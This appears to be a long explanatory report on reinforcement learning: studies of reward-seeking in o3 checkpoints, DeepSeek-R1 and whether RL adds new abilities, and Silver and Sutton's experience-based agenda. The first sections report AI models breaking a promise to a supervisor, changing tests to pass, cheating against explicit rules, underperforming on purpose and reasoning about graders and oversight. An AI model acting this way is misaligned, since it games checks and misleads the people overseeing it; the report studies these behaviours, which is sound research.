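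The gaps in favour of the grader grew from the early checkpoint to the late one, while those between other authorities changed much less:

| Authorities in conflict | Probability that the average gap grew |
|---|---|
| Grader and users | 1.000 |
| Grader and leadership | 1.000 |
| Grader and European law | 1.000 |
| Users and leadership | 0.623 |
| Users and European law | 0.980 |
| Leadership and European law | 0.835 |

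These are probabilities of any growth, however small, so the high figure for users and European law could reflect only a small change. It still suggests that RL may have slightly altered more than the model's attitude to graders.

The trend also varied by task. It was clear on the short Python problems and on a task about keeping a promise. On a set of ethical dilemmas, the probability that the grader's influence had grown relative to the users' was only 0.171, so it probably shrank. On longer programming exercises, the evidence was weak for every pair. Højmark and colleagues do not know why, though the models may have recalled the documents less often in these settings.

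### Breaking a promise to a supervisor

Quotation marks are harmless, so the team repeated the experiment with a test of honesty. In the promise task, the model needs a particular tool to finish a piece of code, but to get the access it needs, it must promise a supervisor never to use that tool. It can then finish the code only by breaking its promise.

One copy of each checkpoint learned that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other learned the reverse. The researchers ran each about 300 times and counted broken promises:

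| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Between the early and late checkpoints, the difference in broken-promise rates between the two beliefs grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Believing that the grader rewarded completion roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by about 68 at the late one.

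The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it learned anything from the documents, so telling it that the grader rewards completion changed little. It may already have assumed that completion was what counted. When it was told that the grader rewards honesty, it kept its word. In one transcript, which the team selected as an illustration, the model recalled that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure, but then predicted that the grader would run the tests and mark unfinished work as a fail, and it broke the promise.

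In a task about falsifying regulatory reports, the difference was again small at the early checkpoint and large at the late one. The late model's honesty in these tasks depended heavily on whether it expected honesty to score well.

### Models that had learned to cheat

A model can learn one narrow trick for passing tests without learning to seek graders' approval in general. To find out whether this usually happens, Højmark and colleagues studied two models from Redwood Research. Redwood had trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 with RL on coding tasks that rewarded any solution that passed the tests, and both had learned to cheat by changing the tests.

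The measurement again used lists and loops on the short Python problems. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over the three conflicts involving the grader, was 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15. Redwood independently had the impression that gpt-oss-120b learned reward-seeking faster.

These figures come from one style choice on one set of problems, but the other style choices followed the same trend there. On the remaining tasks, the cheating models usually followed the grader's preferences more closely too. The main exception was Kimi K2.5 on the promise task. The invented documents never mentioned the tricks the models had learned, so a habit of changing tests cannot by itself explain why they adopted the grader's preference about lists.

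The comparison doesn't include a model that had the same amount of RL on tests it could not cheat, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from learning to cheat and how much came from additional RL on graded coding tasks.

### Other explanations for the trend

The late o3 checkpoint might be better at using information from the documents. It mentioned their claims more often, and among the answers with the longest reasoning on the ten added tasks, the proportion mentioning them rose from about 1% to 11%. However, all four checkpoints recalled the claims about equally well when asked directly.

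The researchers also repeated the analysis using only answers in which the model recalled the preferences correctly. The probability that the grader's influence had grown was still at least 0.997 for all three conflicts. But this filter kept at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers on any of the ten added tasks, so the result depends on very little early data.

Another possibility is that a grader is more closely connected with coding style than a company's leadership is, and that a model that is better at programming makes this connection more readily. The team could test this by setting the grader against Python's official style guide, but has not yet done so. The honesty experiments make this explanation less likely, since keeping a promise isn't a coding convention.

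The method has other limits. The researchers had to adjust the documents and the training many times before they got reliable results, so finding no reward-seeking in a new model could mean either that there was none or that the documents had not worked. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. The evidence that reward-seeking grows during RL comes from one run of one model.

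### Reasoning about graders before and after safety training

OpenAI had already studied the same part of o3's training in *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (2026), mostly by reading the model's written reasoning. Metagaming here means reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the story of the task, like a player in a role-playing game who uses knowledge that the character could not have. It doesn't have to lead to reward-seeking, because a model can think about its grader and then ignore it.

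Metagaming increased during the run in tests of both ability and alignment. The share of alignment tests in which the model remarked that it was taking one rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the run included no alignment tasks. The model also searched more often for a grader among the files it could reach. But successful reward hacking remained very rare throughout this part of training, so a developer who counted only that would have missed the grader's growing influence on the model.

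Højmark and colleagues tested checkpoints that had received no safety training, and OpenAI's figures give some idea of how behaviour changed between the late checkpoint and the released model. In the task about falsifying reports, metagaming fell from 54.9% of cases to 2.7%, and misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI cannot yet tell whether the model became honest for the right reasons or stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight.

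In another task, an impossible coding problem that tests whether the model falsely reports success, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%. In a test where a high score would prevent the model's deployment, metagaming rose from 23.5% to 54.5%, and deliberate underperformance rose from 1.7% to 10.8%. Nobody has published results of the belief experiment for the finished o3, so the 87% figure does not describe that model.

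### Do the results refute Turner?

The late checkpoint's 87% is above Turner's threshold of 70%, but it measures a different choice. The model that broke its promise sacrificed honesty but still completed the task, while Turner's test requires a model to give up the task itself for reward.

Another of the team's tests comes closer. The user asks for an odd number, while a note attached to the request describes a grader that rewards even ones. In a selected transcript, the late checkpoint decided to disregard the user. But across the team's tests of this general kind, the early and late checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in only 39% to 42% of cases.

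The checkpoints largely satisfy the condition about standard RL, since the documents described what graders reward without instructing the models to pursue it. But they don't meet the condition about influencing the reward signal, because a model that switches to single quotation marks to get a higher score isn't tampering with the grader. This evidence therefore doesn't refute either of Turner's predictions.

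The results do count against a different idea, that RL leaves a model with only narrow habits. Such a model, like the kludge in the behavioural selection model, would have no reason to change its quotation marks after learning what a grader prefers. In some situations, and to a measurable degree, the late checkpoint evidently used a belief about its grader to choose its actions. This is at least a component of the reward optimisation that Turner said nobody could yet test for.

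The experiment cannot distinguish a model that values its grader's approval for its own sake from a schemer that seeks approval to achieve some other goal. Højmark and colleagues deliberately define reward-seeking to include both. Their definition also covers seeking approval from graders in tests and monitors in deployment, so it is broader than the pursuit of training reward.

### Recent evidence on cheating

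In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found that rewarding a model for overt cheating made it misbehave more in unfamiliar situations, and that inoculation prompting partly prevented this. OpenAI ran two of the same evaluations on o3's checkpoints and found no misbehaviour, perhaps because successful cheating was rare in that run.

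A similar effect appeared without RL. *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* describes 8,993 tasks that differ in how much harm cheating would do. Models trained on examples of cheating that would do little harm became much more likely to cheat on tasks where it would do serious harm. The prompts stated how the reward would be calculated, so the models did not have to work out what would be rewarded.

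In October 2026, Apollo Research reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, occasionally reasons unprompted about how its actions in training will shape future models. It seemed to be protecting goals it thought its developers wanted, but Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals. A model that earned reward in order to preserve its goals would be seeking reward only as a means.

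The security company Irregular found a plainer case of specification gaming in the same model. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), Irregular was testing how well the model followed instructions and explicitly forbade it to output code from memory. GLM-5.3 repeatedly did so anyway and used the code to reach correct answers. A grader that checked only the answers would have rewarded it for breaking the rule.

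Models differ greatly in how often they cheat. In December 2026, the safety company Gray Swan published results from 25 scenarios, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of cheating, at 0.8%, compared with 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The earlier *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found rates between 0% and 13.9% across 13 models, but the two sets of figures are not comparable because different tasks offer different temptations to cheat.

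Such large differences suggest that RL does not inevitably produce frequent cheating, since all the leading developers use RL. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's explanation that models often learn to cheat when training rewards them for passing a check. Developers can presumably reduce the rate by improving their checks, but a reward-seeker would also cheat less if it believed its graders could detect cheating.

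## DeepSeek-R1 and its successors: how much ability reinforcement learning adds to language models

OpenAI was trying to make o3 better at solving problems when it carried out the RL run that changed the model's attitude to graders. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method for this kind of training, along with the language model DeepSeek-R1. The method clearly raises test scores, but researchers disagree about why. RL may give a model new abilities, or it may only make the model reliable at things it could already do occasionally. The answer matters for step 4 of the definitional argument, the claim that enough RL turns a capable agent into a superintelligent one.

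### Rewarding answers that a program can check

The method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, starts with a base model, which has learned only to predict text. The model writes several answers to the same question, with its reasoning, and a program scores each one. In mathematics the program compares the final answer with the known solution, and in programming it runs the code on tests. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

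DeepSeek used a policy-gradient algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). If answer i earns reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes four answers and only the first is correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong answer gets −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The algorithm then makes the whole correct answer more likely, including any unnecessary steps, with a weight of 1.73, and makes each wrong answer less likely, with a weight of 0.58.

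When the four answers are all right or all wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group has no effect. The model therefore learns only from questions that it gets right only some of the time.

The group's mean does the same job as the baseline in the bandit example. PPO usually gets its baseline from a second network about as large as the model, and GRPO does not need that network.

### What DeepSeek-R1-Zero gained

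DeepSeek first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, with RL alone. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that this training started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion parameters that had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). At each step, R1-Zero wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps.

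The program rewarded correct answers and a layout that separated them from the reasoning. It did not score the reasoning, and the researchers gave the model no worked examples to imitate. They did not use a neural network to score answers, because they had found that models learn to exploit such networks during long training runs.

On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, R1-Zero's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. It reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common of 16 answers. The model's answers grew steadily longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches. When the researchers doubled the maximum answer length late in training, both length and scores jumped. Part of the gain therefore came from doing more computation per question, though RL had taught the model to make good use of it.

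R1-Zero mixed Chinese and English in its reasoning and was weak at tasks such as writing. The released model, R1, went through several more stages, including supervised training on about 800,000 examples and further RL. These stages added less than two points to the AIME score, but they raised the model's rating on the programming site Codeforces from 1,444 to 2,029 and made its general answers much better. RL alone therefore did not produce all of R1's abilities.

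Guo and colleagues give the base model much of the credit, even for R1-Zero. The base model's pretraining text contained a lot of mathematics and code, and some of the web pages included answers written by OpenAI's models. The model could already produce plausible solutions, and RL could find and strengthen the good ones.

### What happens with many attempts

A single score does not distinguish a model that cannot solve a problem from one that solves it once in a hundred attempts. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it within k attempts is

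1 − (1 − p)^k

A base model might solve the easier of two test problems 10% of the time and the harder one 1% of the time. After RL, it might solve the easier one 90% of the time and the harder one never.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 18 | 51% | 50% |
| 256 | 96% | 50% |

Reinforcement learning has made the model eight times as good on a single attempt, but the base model can solve a problem that the trained model cannot.

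Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared base models of up to 32 billion parameters with RL-trained versions on tests of mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. The RL-trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On the Minerva mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In one of the team's own training runs, the score for a single attempt on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the score for 256 attempts fell.

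Lucky guesses probably don't explain all of the base models' success in mathematics, although a faulty argument can end in the right number. The researchers read the answers to 25 school-level problems that a base model had solved less than 5% of the time, and found at least one valid argument for 24 of them. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, since the code had to pass every test.

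In another check, they measured the probability the base model assigned to the RL version's answers. These were about as probable as the more likely of the base model's own answers, which suggests that RL had selected existing lines of reasoning. The check covered only two problems.

Distillation trains a model on the written answers of a stronger one. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way on R1's answers did better than its base model at every number of attempts. The pass@k test can therefore detect an expansion of ability, which makes it more significant that Yue and colleagues didn't find one after RL. But they didn't test R1-Zero, which was much larger than their models, and they left open whether models given more RL would eventually overtake their base models.

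### Problems that the base model never solved

Later studies looked at which problems a model learns to solve and which it loses the ability to solve. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that the losses are among problems the base model solves only rarely. Training can settle on a wrong approach before the right one has appeared. If the right approach has a 1% chance of appearing in each answer, 85% of groups of 16 answers will not contain it. Training cannot reinforce an approach that does not appear, just as it could not reinforce button-pressing in the robot that never happened to press its reward button.

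*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) provides the strongest evidence against Yue's conclusion. The researchers selected problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. During ordinary RL, the model became able to solve a fair number of these, both on a separate benchmark and among problems like those in training. As training continued, it lost the ability to solve other problems, and these losses increasingly offset the gains. When the researchers restricted updates to the hardest problems, the model's pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's.

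Pass@256 is a net figure, so it can fall even when there are real gains. However, failing 256 times doesn't prove that a problem is beyond the base model. A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success on each attempt would fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time.

Research continues to support both sides. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that RL with a curriculum can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that RL changed models' arithmetic answers without reshaping how they represented reasoning errors internally.

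Much of this disagreement may be about what counts as a new ability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a long chain of reasoning falls exponentially with its length. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will solve a 50-step problem about once in 70,000 attempts. If RL raises the success rate per step to 99%, the model will solve the problem about 60% of the time, although it has not learned any new kind of step.

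A user would be right to say that the model had gained an ability, and someone who examined the individual steps would also be right to say that RL had only made it more reliable. Greater reliability alone could greatly improve a model's performance on tasks that it can break into familiar steps, but it would not help with a problem that requires an idea the base model never produces.

### How much a reward can teach

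A model gets a correction at every token during pretraining. In RL it may write tens of thousands of tokens before it receives one reward. *Thinking through how pretraining vs RL learn* argues that each reward also carries little information. If a model gives the right answer with probability p, seeing the right answer provides −log₂(p) bits of information. Finding out only whether its own answer was right provides, on average, at most

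−p log₂(p) − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

| Chance of the right answer | Model sees the right answer | Model learns only pass or fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 bits | 0.0002 bits |
| 1 in 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| 9 in 10 | 0.15 bits | 0.47 bits |

An untrained model choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 is in the first row, where pass-or-fail rewards are almost useless. These rewards become informative only once the model succeeds fairly often, and pretraining can get it to that point. R1-Zero began with a success rate of 15.6% on the AIME problems. At that rate, each pass or fail provides up to 0.62 bits of information.

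Even so, the 5.3 million answers in R1-Zero's training could have provided at most 5.3 million bits about correctness, less than a megabyte. A signal that small probably could not have taught the model much mathematics from scratch. This supports the view that RL mainly selected and combined abilities the model already had from pretraining.

The number of bits in the rewards does not limit an agent's ability. AlphaGo Zero became superhuman from scratch in 4.9 million games, each of which gave only a win or a loss as its reward, because the network also learned much from the results of its search. R1-Zero had no separate search program, but it could try several approaches within one answer, and RL strengthened whatever led to a correct result. A bit of reward can also be more useful than a bit of pretraining data, because it concerns the task itself, while many of the bits in pretraining concern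 spelling or trivia.

### Different abilities after similar pretraining

Comparing models that are equally good at predicting text gives a rough idea of what later training adds. The usual measure is pretraining loss, or log-perplexity:

loss = −(1/T) × Σ log P(token t | earlier tokens)

This is the average surprise per token over a text of T tokens that the model has not seen before, so a lower loss is better. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that it does not depend on the RL stage. Jared Kaplan is the chief science officer of Anthropic, and he compared the losses of several OpenAI models with their scores on a general index of ability that Anthropic uses internally. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports the figures:

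| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss hardly changed. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) credits much of that gain to RL. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. It still scores 10 points higher than GPT-4o, so better pretraining helps as well. The effect was smaller for Anthropic's models, whose score rose from 130 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 140 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet at almost the same loss.

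The 22 points include the effects of everything that changed after pretraining. For example, o3 does far more computation for each answer than GPT-4o. As with R1-Zero, the extra computation helps because the model learned to use it during training, so there is no obvious way to separate the effect of the training from that of the computation. Models with equal losses may also have learned from different data.

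Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, puts more weight on pretraining. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he argues that pretraining creates latent abilities, which developers draw out by prompting, fine-tuning or RL. For instance, GPT-4 could already use written reasoning productively, which led OpenAI to train models specifically to reason. Pachocki acknowledges that his measure misses the large gains from such reasoning.

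OpenAI's own data suggest how large those gains were. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi observes that loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came after pretraining. The research organisation METR measures a model's ability by how long the programming tasks it can complete would take a person. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR's estimate rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 40 minutes for o1 and 3 hours for GPT-5, an increase of about 45-fold over a period when loss changed little.

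However, OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens during this period, which could distort the comparison of loss figures. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact.

Broader trends are consistent with RL playing an important role, but they do not isolate its effect. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its general index had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. That timing roughly matches the rise of reasoning models, although April 2024 was several months before OpenAI released o1. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

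Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits to AI progress based partly on pretraining loss. Kaplan's comparison implies that GPT-4.5 would have hit such a limit before o3, which is more capable. Kaplan also warns that developers would respond by doing more RL, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that Anthropic has thousands of RL environments and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

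### Whether RL explains the abilities of late 2026

Pretraining began to improve quickly again with GPT-5.3, so it is harder to say what produced the latest gains. The most striking gains are in mathematics, where AI systems now solve famous open problems. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for more than a year when it upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76. According to Pachocki, that model then began to produce groundbreaking results.

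The timing suggests that better pretraining was important, perhaps necessary. But Pachocki does not compare the new model with an older one given the same RL, so the results don't show that pretraining was sufficient. Mathematics is also well suited to RL, as AlphaProof's results suggest.

Mathematics scores have changed just as abruptly. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on the hardest part of FrontierMath in early 2026, and Claude Fable 5 scored 88% by June. The models differ in pretraining, RL and computation per answer, so the gain can't be attributed to RL alone.

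The length of tasks that models can complete has also kept growing, but it has become harder to measure. In February 2026, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a range of 5 to 66 hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then cheated so often that its estimate depended mainly on how METR treated the cheating (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*). The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and over 270 hours if it counted as success, and METR endorsed neither figure. METR later introduced harder tasks, and in November 2026 it estimated that public models could manage tasks of up to 27 hours.

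These results show rapid progress in software, where developers can check much of the work automatically. DeepSeek did little RL on software engineering for R1 because evaluating each attempt took too long, and R1 was not much better at it than DeepSeek's earlier model. The later progress indicates that this barrier was not permanent, but the results do not show how much of the improvement came from RL.

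AI assistance with research also makes it harder to tell how much RL adds to a model's ability. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that scores for Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that a faster increase in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The models could be helping with pretraining, RL or the design of experiments, so the finding does not show that any one of them caused the acceleration.

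Developers could separate the contributions of pretraining and RL by applying the same RL run to base models with different losses, and by giving one base model different amounts of RL. R1-Zero is still a clearer case than the 2026 models because its scores before and after RL come from the same base model. Even there, RL accounts only for the improvement, not for everything the finished model can do.

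### Inventing a better training method

Enough RL might eventually produce models that improve their own training, which would make the limits of today's methods less important. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested part of this ability for the research group Epoch AI. Models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better but still did not match the human method, even though they already knew of it.

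*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes a similar failure. Agents had six days to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. They completed all the engineering without human help but made little progress on the questions, and the papers' original authors rejected both results.

Guo and colleagues expect RL to make machines better than humans at any task with a reliable checker. Open-ended research often lacks one, since experts may disagree about whether an idea is worthwhile. The lack of a checker cannot fully explain Epoch AI's result, though, because an experiment can measure how well a training method works. But each experiment requires training a model, which costs far more than checking the answer to a mathematics problem. If good ideas are also rare, a model could run many expensive experiments before it received a reward it could learn from.

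## Silver and Sutton's proposal: superintelligence from experience instead of human data

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, co-author of the standard RL textbook, doubt that AI trained mainly on human data can go far beyond what people already know. They propose agents that learn mostly from their own experience, which they expect to become superhuman in many fields. Silver and Sutton have each since started a company to build such agents.

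### Is reward enough?

The proposal goes back to *Reward is enough*, a 2021 paper that Silver and Sutton wrote with Satinder Singh and Doina Precup. It hypothesises that intelligence and its associated abilities serve to maximise reward. For example, a squirrel that tries to avoid hunger needs perception to find good nuts, planning to choose hiding places, memory to find them again and social intelligence to mislead thieves, so these abilities don't need separate rewards.

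According to the paper, the choice of reward probably matters surprisingly little. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for every round pebble it collects. To collect a great many, it might have to understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help or start a pebble-collecting company.

This part of the argument is close to a truism, because if success in an environment requires memory, an agent that succeeds there must have memory. The paper makes a bolder claim when it conjectures that powerful agents learning by trial and error in rich environments will acquire these abilities. It offers no guarantee of how much experience they would need, and it acknowledges that its examples, mostly games, are far narrower than the natural world.

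Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar Reward Is Not Enough* (2022) that some aspects of intelligence require several rewards, one for each objective, and that a single reward is too dangerous for general AI even if it produces intelligence. For example, if a kitchen robot's only reward is the sum of cleanliness and child safety, the robot can make up for a dangerous act by cleaning more. Designers could write a safety threshold into a single reward, but they would have to choose the right threshold in advance. An agent that tracked the two objectives separately could adapt more easily when people changed their priorities.

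Alexander's *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?* tests the conjecture on the design of RL agents, an ability the 2021 paper does not discuss. People can design such agents, so an AI with general human ability should be able to as well. If reward is enough, some environment must therefore reward an agent for designing good agents. Rewarding another task that seems to require such designs would be unreliable, because the agent might find a way to complete the task without them, just as game-playing agents exploit bugs. Similarly, the pebble collector needs to understand tides only if it has no easier way to raise its count, such as interfering with the counter.

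In the environment Alexander describes, the agent gets a set number of keystrokes to write a child agent, and the parent's reward is the child's score on some measure of quality. Finding a suitable measure is difficult. Legg and Hutter's formula is an obvious candidate, but no computer can calculate it exactly.

### Learning rules discovered by machine

A narrower version of Alexander's idea has worked. In *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (*Nature*, 2025), Junhyuk Oh, Silver and colleagues had a machine find the rule by which agents learn. A neural network, rather than a hand-written rule such as Q-learning's, determined how each agent updated its policy and predictions. The researchers used this network to train many agents in many environments, and adjusted it so that the agents would collect more reward.

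The resulting rule outperformed every existing rule on the Atari games. It also beat several leading algorithms on benchmarks that had played no part in its discovery, so its advantage was not limited to Atari. Quality was easy to measure because every game has a score. People still chose the environments and designed the outer process that improved the rule, whereas Alexander imagines an agent deciding to build a better agent.

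### The four elements of the proposal

Silver and Sutton's *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) describes two recent eras of AI and proposes a third. In the era of simulation, programs like AlphaZero discovered knowledge for themselves, but only on closed problems with exact rewards. In the era of human data, language models became far more general but lost much of this ability to discover. The era of experience would combine the generality of language models with the earlier programs' ability to discover knowledge.

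Agents would learn from long streams of experience, whereas chatbots in 2025 mostly handled short, separate conversations. A health assistant could follow someone's sleep and exercise for months, learn from the results, and recommend something unpleasant now for a benefit next year.

The agents would also act on the world and observe it directly, not only through conversation. An agent might run code, point a telescope or operate a robotic arm in a laboratory.

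The agents' rewards would be grounded, meaning they would depend on what an action caused. If an expert marks a cake recipe after only reading it, an agent trained on such marks cannot learn to prefer a recipe that the expert underrates. Someone who eats the cake and reports how it tasted provides a grounded reward. Rewards can therefore still come from people, as well as from exam results, profits or measurements of carbon dioxide.

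Finally, the agents would plan with a model of the world learned from experience. The health assistant might predict how joining a gym would affect its user's heart rate. Agents might also learn to reason in ways that do not resemble human language. Silver and Sutton point out that an agent trained on the human thought of 5,000 years ago might have explained physics in terms of spirits, and that people replaced such ideas by testing them against the world.

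Silver and Sutton's proposal allows an agent to start with human data. Their example, AlphaProof, began with about a hundred thousand human proofs and then generated a hundred million more.

### A reward that the user can adjust

An agent that maximised only profit or only exam results would make a poor general assistant. Silver and Sutton therefore suggest a neural network that takes the user's goal as input and computes a suitable reward from many signals. The user's satisfaction is then the feedback used to adjust the network. They call this bi-level optimisation because the agent optimises the signals, while adjusting the network optimises the user's satisfaction.

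A fitness assistant might start with the reward

r = 0.5 × (steps / 10,000) + 0.5 × (hours of sleep / 8)

A day with 10,000 steps and eight hours of sleep earns a reward of 1. A day with 20,000 steps and six hours of sleep earns 1.375, so the assistant pushes its user towards exhaustion. The user complains, and the outer process changes the weights to 0.1 for steps and 0.9 for sleep. The 20,000-step day now earns 0.875 and the 10,000-step day still earns 1, so the assistant changes its advice. The scheme is designed to let a small amount of human feedback redirect a large amount of automatic learning in this way.

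### Ineffable Intelligence and Oak Lab

Silver left DeepMind to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that Fortune (2026) dates to November 2025. In *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep*, Kahn (2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, Europe's largest seed investment ever, at a valuation of $5 billion. Oh will run its reinforcement learning work. In *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, Stanciuc (2026) reports that the company will train its agents on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips.

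*Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by the company's investor Sequoia Capital, describes the aim as a "superlearner" that discovers all knowledge through its own experience, without pretraining or imitation. This aim is stricter than the 2025 paper's proposal, which treats human data as a useful starting point. The company's announcements so far have been about money, staff and computers, so the evidence for its approach is its founders' earlier work.

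Sutton founded Oak Lab in July 2026 with Khurram Javed, his former student. He considers current deep learning "weak and inefficient", according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. Oak Lab hopes eventually to build a trillion-parameter agent that can learn and plan as events unfold while using 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. The company is in its earliest stages and wants agents to learn without storing and replaying past data (Nichols, 2026, *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*).

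The two companies seem to disagree about simulation. Ineffable's agent is meant to learn "in a world built to teach it", in Sequoia Capital's words. Sutton and Javed believe the real world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, which they call the big world hypothesis. In Sequoia Capital's podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they call synthetic data "a big mistake" and argue that an agent must keep updating its approximations.

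AlphaZero did not have this problem, because its simulator reproduced the game of chess exactly. A simulator of a hospital or a company would leave things out, and an agent trained in it could learn to rely on behaviour that works only because those things are missing. But an agent that learns only in the real world can't make the millions of quick attempts that made AlphaZero possible.

### Does human data impose a ceiling?

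Imitation has clear limits. *Reward is enough* observes that no amount of data on squirrels gathering nuts is likely to show how to build a nut harvester. AlphaGo Zero, which learned by self-play, surpassed a similar network trained to imitate human experts.

DeepMind's *From AGI to ASI* discusses a related worry called the abstraction barrier. If a model were trained on as much text as today's models, but that text contained only the science known before Newton, it would probably not arrive at general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as universal gravitation. On this hypothesis, current models are good at recombining human concepts but may be unable to form fundamentally new ones from raw data. The example is plausible but untested, since nobody has trained such a model at that scale.

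Models that start from human text have nevertheless produced new results. *From AGI to ASI* lists a proof that solutions to a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time, and a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about quantum computing. Both proofs, however, answer questions that people had already posed in terms they had already defined.

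This progress doesn't contradict Silver and Sutton, who said only that imitating humans *in isolation* was unlikely to produce superhuman intelligence across many important subjects. Language models now also get a great deal of RL. *From AGI to ASI* reports that the later stages of training, often built from artificial RL tasks, have begun to use as much computing power as pretraining, or more. The evidence therefore supports adding experience to human data, but gives much less support to Ineffable's decision to leave human data out. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* notes that some researchers at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic still think language models have a lot of potential.

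### The cost of starting from nothing

Pretraining on human text helps an agent reach its first rewards. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, with ten options at each step, and gives a reward only if every step is right. An agent that chooses at random succeeds on average once in 10²⁰ attempts, which would take about three million years at a million attempts per second. A pretrained model that gets each step right 80% of the time succeeds about once in 87 attempts, and RL can then improve it.

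An agent without human data needs another way to start learning. Designers can arrange tasks from easy to hard, and self-play does this automatically, because a beginner's opponent is also a beginner. *Reward is enough* says that an agent can also learn from more than the reward, for instance by predicting what it will observe next. These methods have worked in games, but nobody has yet used them to teach an agent chemistry or law from scratch.

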